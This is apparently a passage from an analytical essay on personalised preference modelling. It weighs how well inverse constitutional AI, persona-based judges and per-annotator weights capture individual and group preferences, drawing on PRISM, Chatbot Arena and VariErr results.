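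They used PRISM to try to explain an earlier finding about two groups of participants. Group A, born in one region, ranked Mistral-7b higher than participants in general did, and Group B, from another, ranked Llama-2-7b lower. The researchers took 30 pairs in which someone in Group A had preferred Mistral-7b to another model, and 80 in which someone in Group B had rejected Llama-2-7b. Again, each constitution fitted its own group best. Group A's constitutions favoured concise answers. Group B's were more varied but often favoured more detailed descriptions.

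The team tested the PRISM constitutions, like the personal ones, on the labels it had used to extract them. That makes the results much weaker evidence of a difference between people, because a constitution will usually fit the labels that produced it better than other labels, even if the two groups have identical preferences. Suppose again that ICAI tested 400 principles unrelated to the choices. By chance, about one of them would match at least 23 of Group A's 30 labels, or 77%. On Group B's 80 labels, the best would match about 53, or 66%. Each group's best principle would match only about half of the other group's labels, which would look like a failure to transfer.

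The way the researchers chose the PRISM pairs causes another problem, which a held-out test set wouldn't solve. Mistral-7b wrote the winning response in all of Group A's pairs, so any principle that picks out Mistral-7b's style will reproduce those labels. The principle "select the more concise response" may therefore describe how Mistral-7b writes rather than why Group A liked its responses. Running ICAI on pairs in which people outside Group A preferred Mistral-7b would help check this. If the same principles came out, they wouldn't explain what was different about Group A.

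Findeis and colleagues conclude that the personal constitutions "successfully capture individual differences". The experiments show that ICAI can summarise a small set of choices in a way that distinguishes it from another set, but not that the principles would predict the next choice by the same user or group.

### Choosing an explanation that suits a prejudice

Findeis and colleagues' warning about "cherry-picked" explanations matters most for group constitutions. If a group tends to choose short answers, "select the response that gets to the point", "select the response that avoids complex reasoning" and "select the response that is quicker to read" might all fit its labels about equally well. Someone who wanted to insult the group could publish the one about complex reasoning, along with its genuine accuracy score.

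Even without bad intentions, an analyst who runs ICAI six times on a group's labels may be most convinced by the constitution that matches her expectations. Researchers can guard against this by publishing the constitutions from every run and testing them on labels from group members left out of those runs. They can also run ICAI on randomly formed groups of the same size. If these yield equally striking constitutions, the differences between the real groups' constitutions may be due to chance.

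### Predicting one person's other choices

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) did use held-out choices. Their method writes a persona for each user, a short description that serves much the same purpose as a personal constitution. A language model predicts which response the user preferred in each of several pairs and explains each prediction. The method discards the explanations that led to wrong predictions, keeps the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices, and has the model turn that set into a persona. It can also give the judge model a few of the user's past choices as examples.

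The benchmark covers 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of seven pairs each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22. It includes only pairs on which several judge models disagreed, so its accuracies are lower than those of pooled constitutions on ordinary pairs, and the two can't be compared. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in Ryan and colleagues' main comparison.

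| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that knows nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| Judge with persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model trained on many users' labels | 71.5% | 63.5% |

The margin of error for the judges is about four points on Chatbot Arena and just over one on PRISM. The persona alone didn't help this judge, but a few examples of the user's choices did. Personas worked better with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt for writing them had been tuned on the larger model, raising accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.0% on PRISM. Demographic details helped the two smaller models a little but not the largest one, which is another reason to be careful about explaining a person's choices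 by their group.

The pooled reward model did best, even without information about individual users. It was trained on about 23,000 Chatbot Arena pairs or 43,500 PRISM pairs, and adding personas changed its accuracy by less than a point. A reward model can learn far more from those pairs than a short list of principles can hold, so this result doesn't show that a pooled constitution would beat personal ones. Ryan and colleagues didn't test a pooled constitution, and Findeis and colleagues had no held-out labels for their separate ones, so we can't tell from either study whether pooled or personal constitutions predict better.

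The personas also provide only a little information about what users meant. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare them with the PRISM participants' own statements of what they wanted from AI, which were two to five sentences long according to *PRISM-X* (2026). In this comparison, 56% of the 70B model's personas strongly matched the right user's statement, but 46% to 47% also matched a random user's statement. Most of the matches could therefore come from wishes that many people share, such as the wish for accurate and clear answers.

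Annotators' written explanations contain more information about them, though it takes many explanations to identify an annotator reliably. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* tests this on the four annotators in VariErr, the dataset of explained judgements about pairs of sentences. A classifier given one label and explanation, with much of the sentence pair's content removed, identified the annotator about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With averages over 50 annotations, it was right 96% of the time.

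The researchers' method, cross-annotator preference optimisation, trains a model to imitate an annotator by preferring that annotator's answer to another annotator's equally valid answer about the same sentences. They report that it imitates annotators better than ordinary fine-tuning, and that prompting was limited and unstable even with 50 examples or a written value profile. But some of what identifies an annotator is writing style, so imitating annotators well doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned their reasons. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words such as "may" and "could".

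### Fewer labels per person

Separate constitutions can describe real differences, but each one must come from fewer labels. A variation on the example about length shows when this trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose each annotator prefers either shorter or longer answers but follows that preference in only 65% of pairs. Researchers can use the majority's rule for everyone, or give each person whichever rule matches more of her own labels. The table shows the share of new choices each approach would predict correctly.

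| Annotators who prefer short and long answers | Majority's rule for everyone | Own rule, from 9 labels | Own rule, from 25 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| 90 and 10 | 62% | 60% | 63% |

When annotators split 60 to 40, nine labels per person are enough for separate rules to predict choices better on average than the majority's rule. When they split 90 to 10, nine labels are too few, because about one person in six gets the wrong rule by chance, and separate rules need 17 labels per person to match the majority's rule. Even with nine labels, though, separate rules work better for the ten dissenters, predicting 60% of their choices. The majority's rule predicts only 35%, which is worse than guessing.

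This calculation involves a choice between only two rules, but ICAI chooses among many, so it needs more labels to avoid picking one that fits by luck. More labels helped in Ryan and colleagues' experiments. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by almost 0.8 points for each extra pair a user had labelled, and five pairs were enough to beat a judge that had no information about the user. *P-GenRM* (2026), which describes a personalised reward model, lists its need for three past choices per user as a limitation, so even a dozen labels may be hard to collect in practice.

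One compromise is to sort people into a few groups by how they choose, as the shared value profiles did. Another is to start from the pooled preferences and adjust them for each person. Movva and colleagues did this with the features that WIMHF found in Community Alignment. They let annotator $a$ have her own weight for feature $j$, drawn from a distribution around the average:

$$\beta_{j,a}\sim\mathcal{N}(\beta_j,\tau_j^2).$$

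$\beta_j$ is the average weight and $\tau_j$ measures how much people differ. An annotator's weight starts close to the average and moves away from it only as she labels more.

People differed most about whether a response should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Annotators as a whole strongly preferred lists, but by the model's estimate 18% preferred paragraphs, and a pooled constitution that favours lists would be wrong about them. Adjusting this one weight raised the AUC on annotators' held-out conversations by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations per person. With fewer conversations, it helped to choose ones in which the responses differed clearly in layout.

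The gain is small, partly because Movva and colleagues deliberately adjusted only formatting. They argue that adapting a model to each user's political or moral views could trap people in echo chambers. That is a good reason to limit how a model uses someone's personal constitution, but a constitution meant to describe a person's choices would still have to include any such views that affected those choices.
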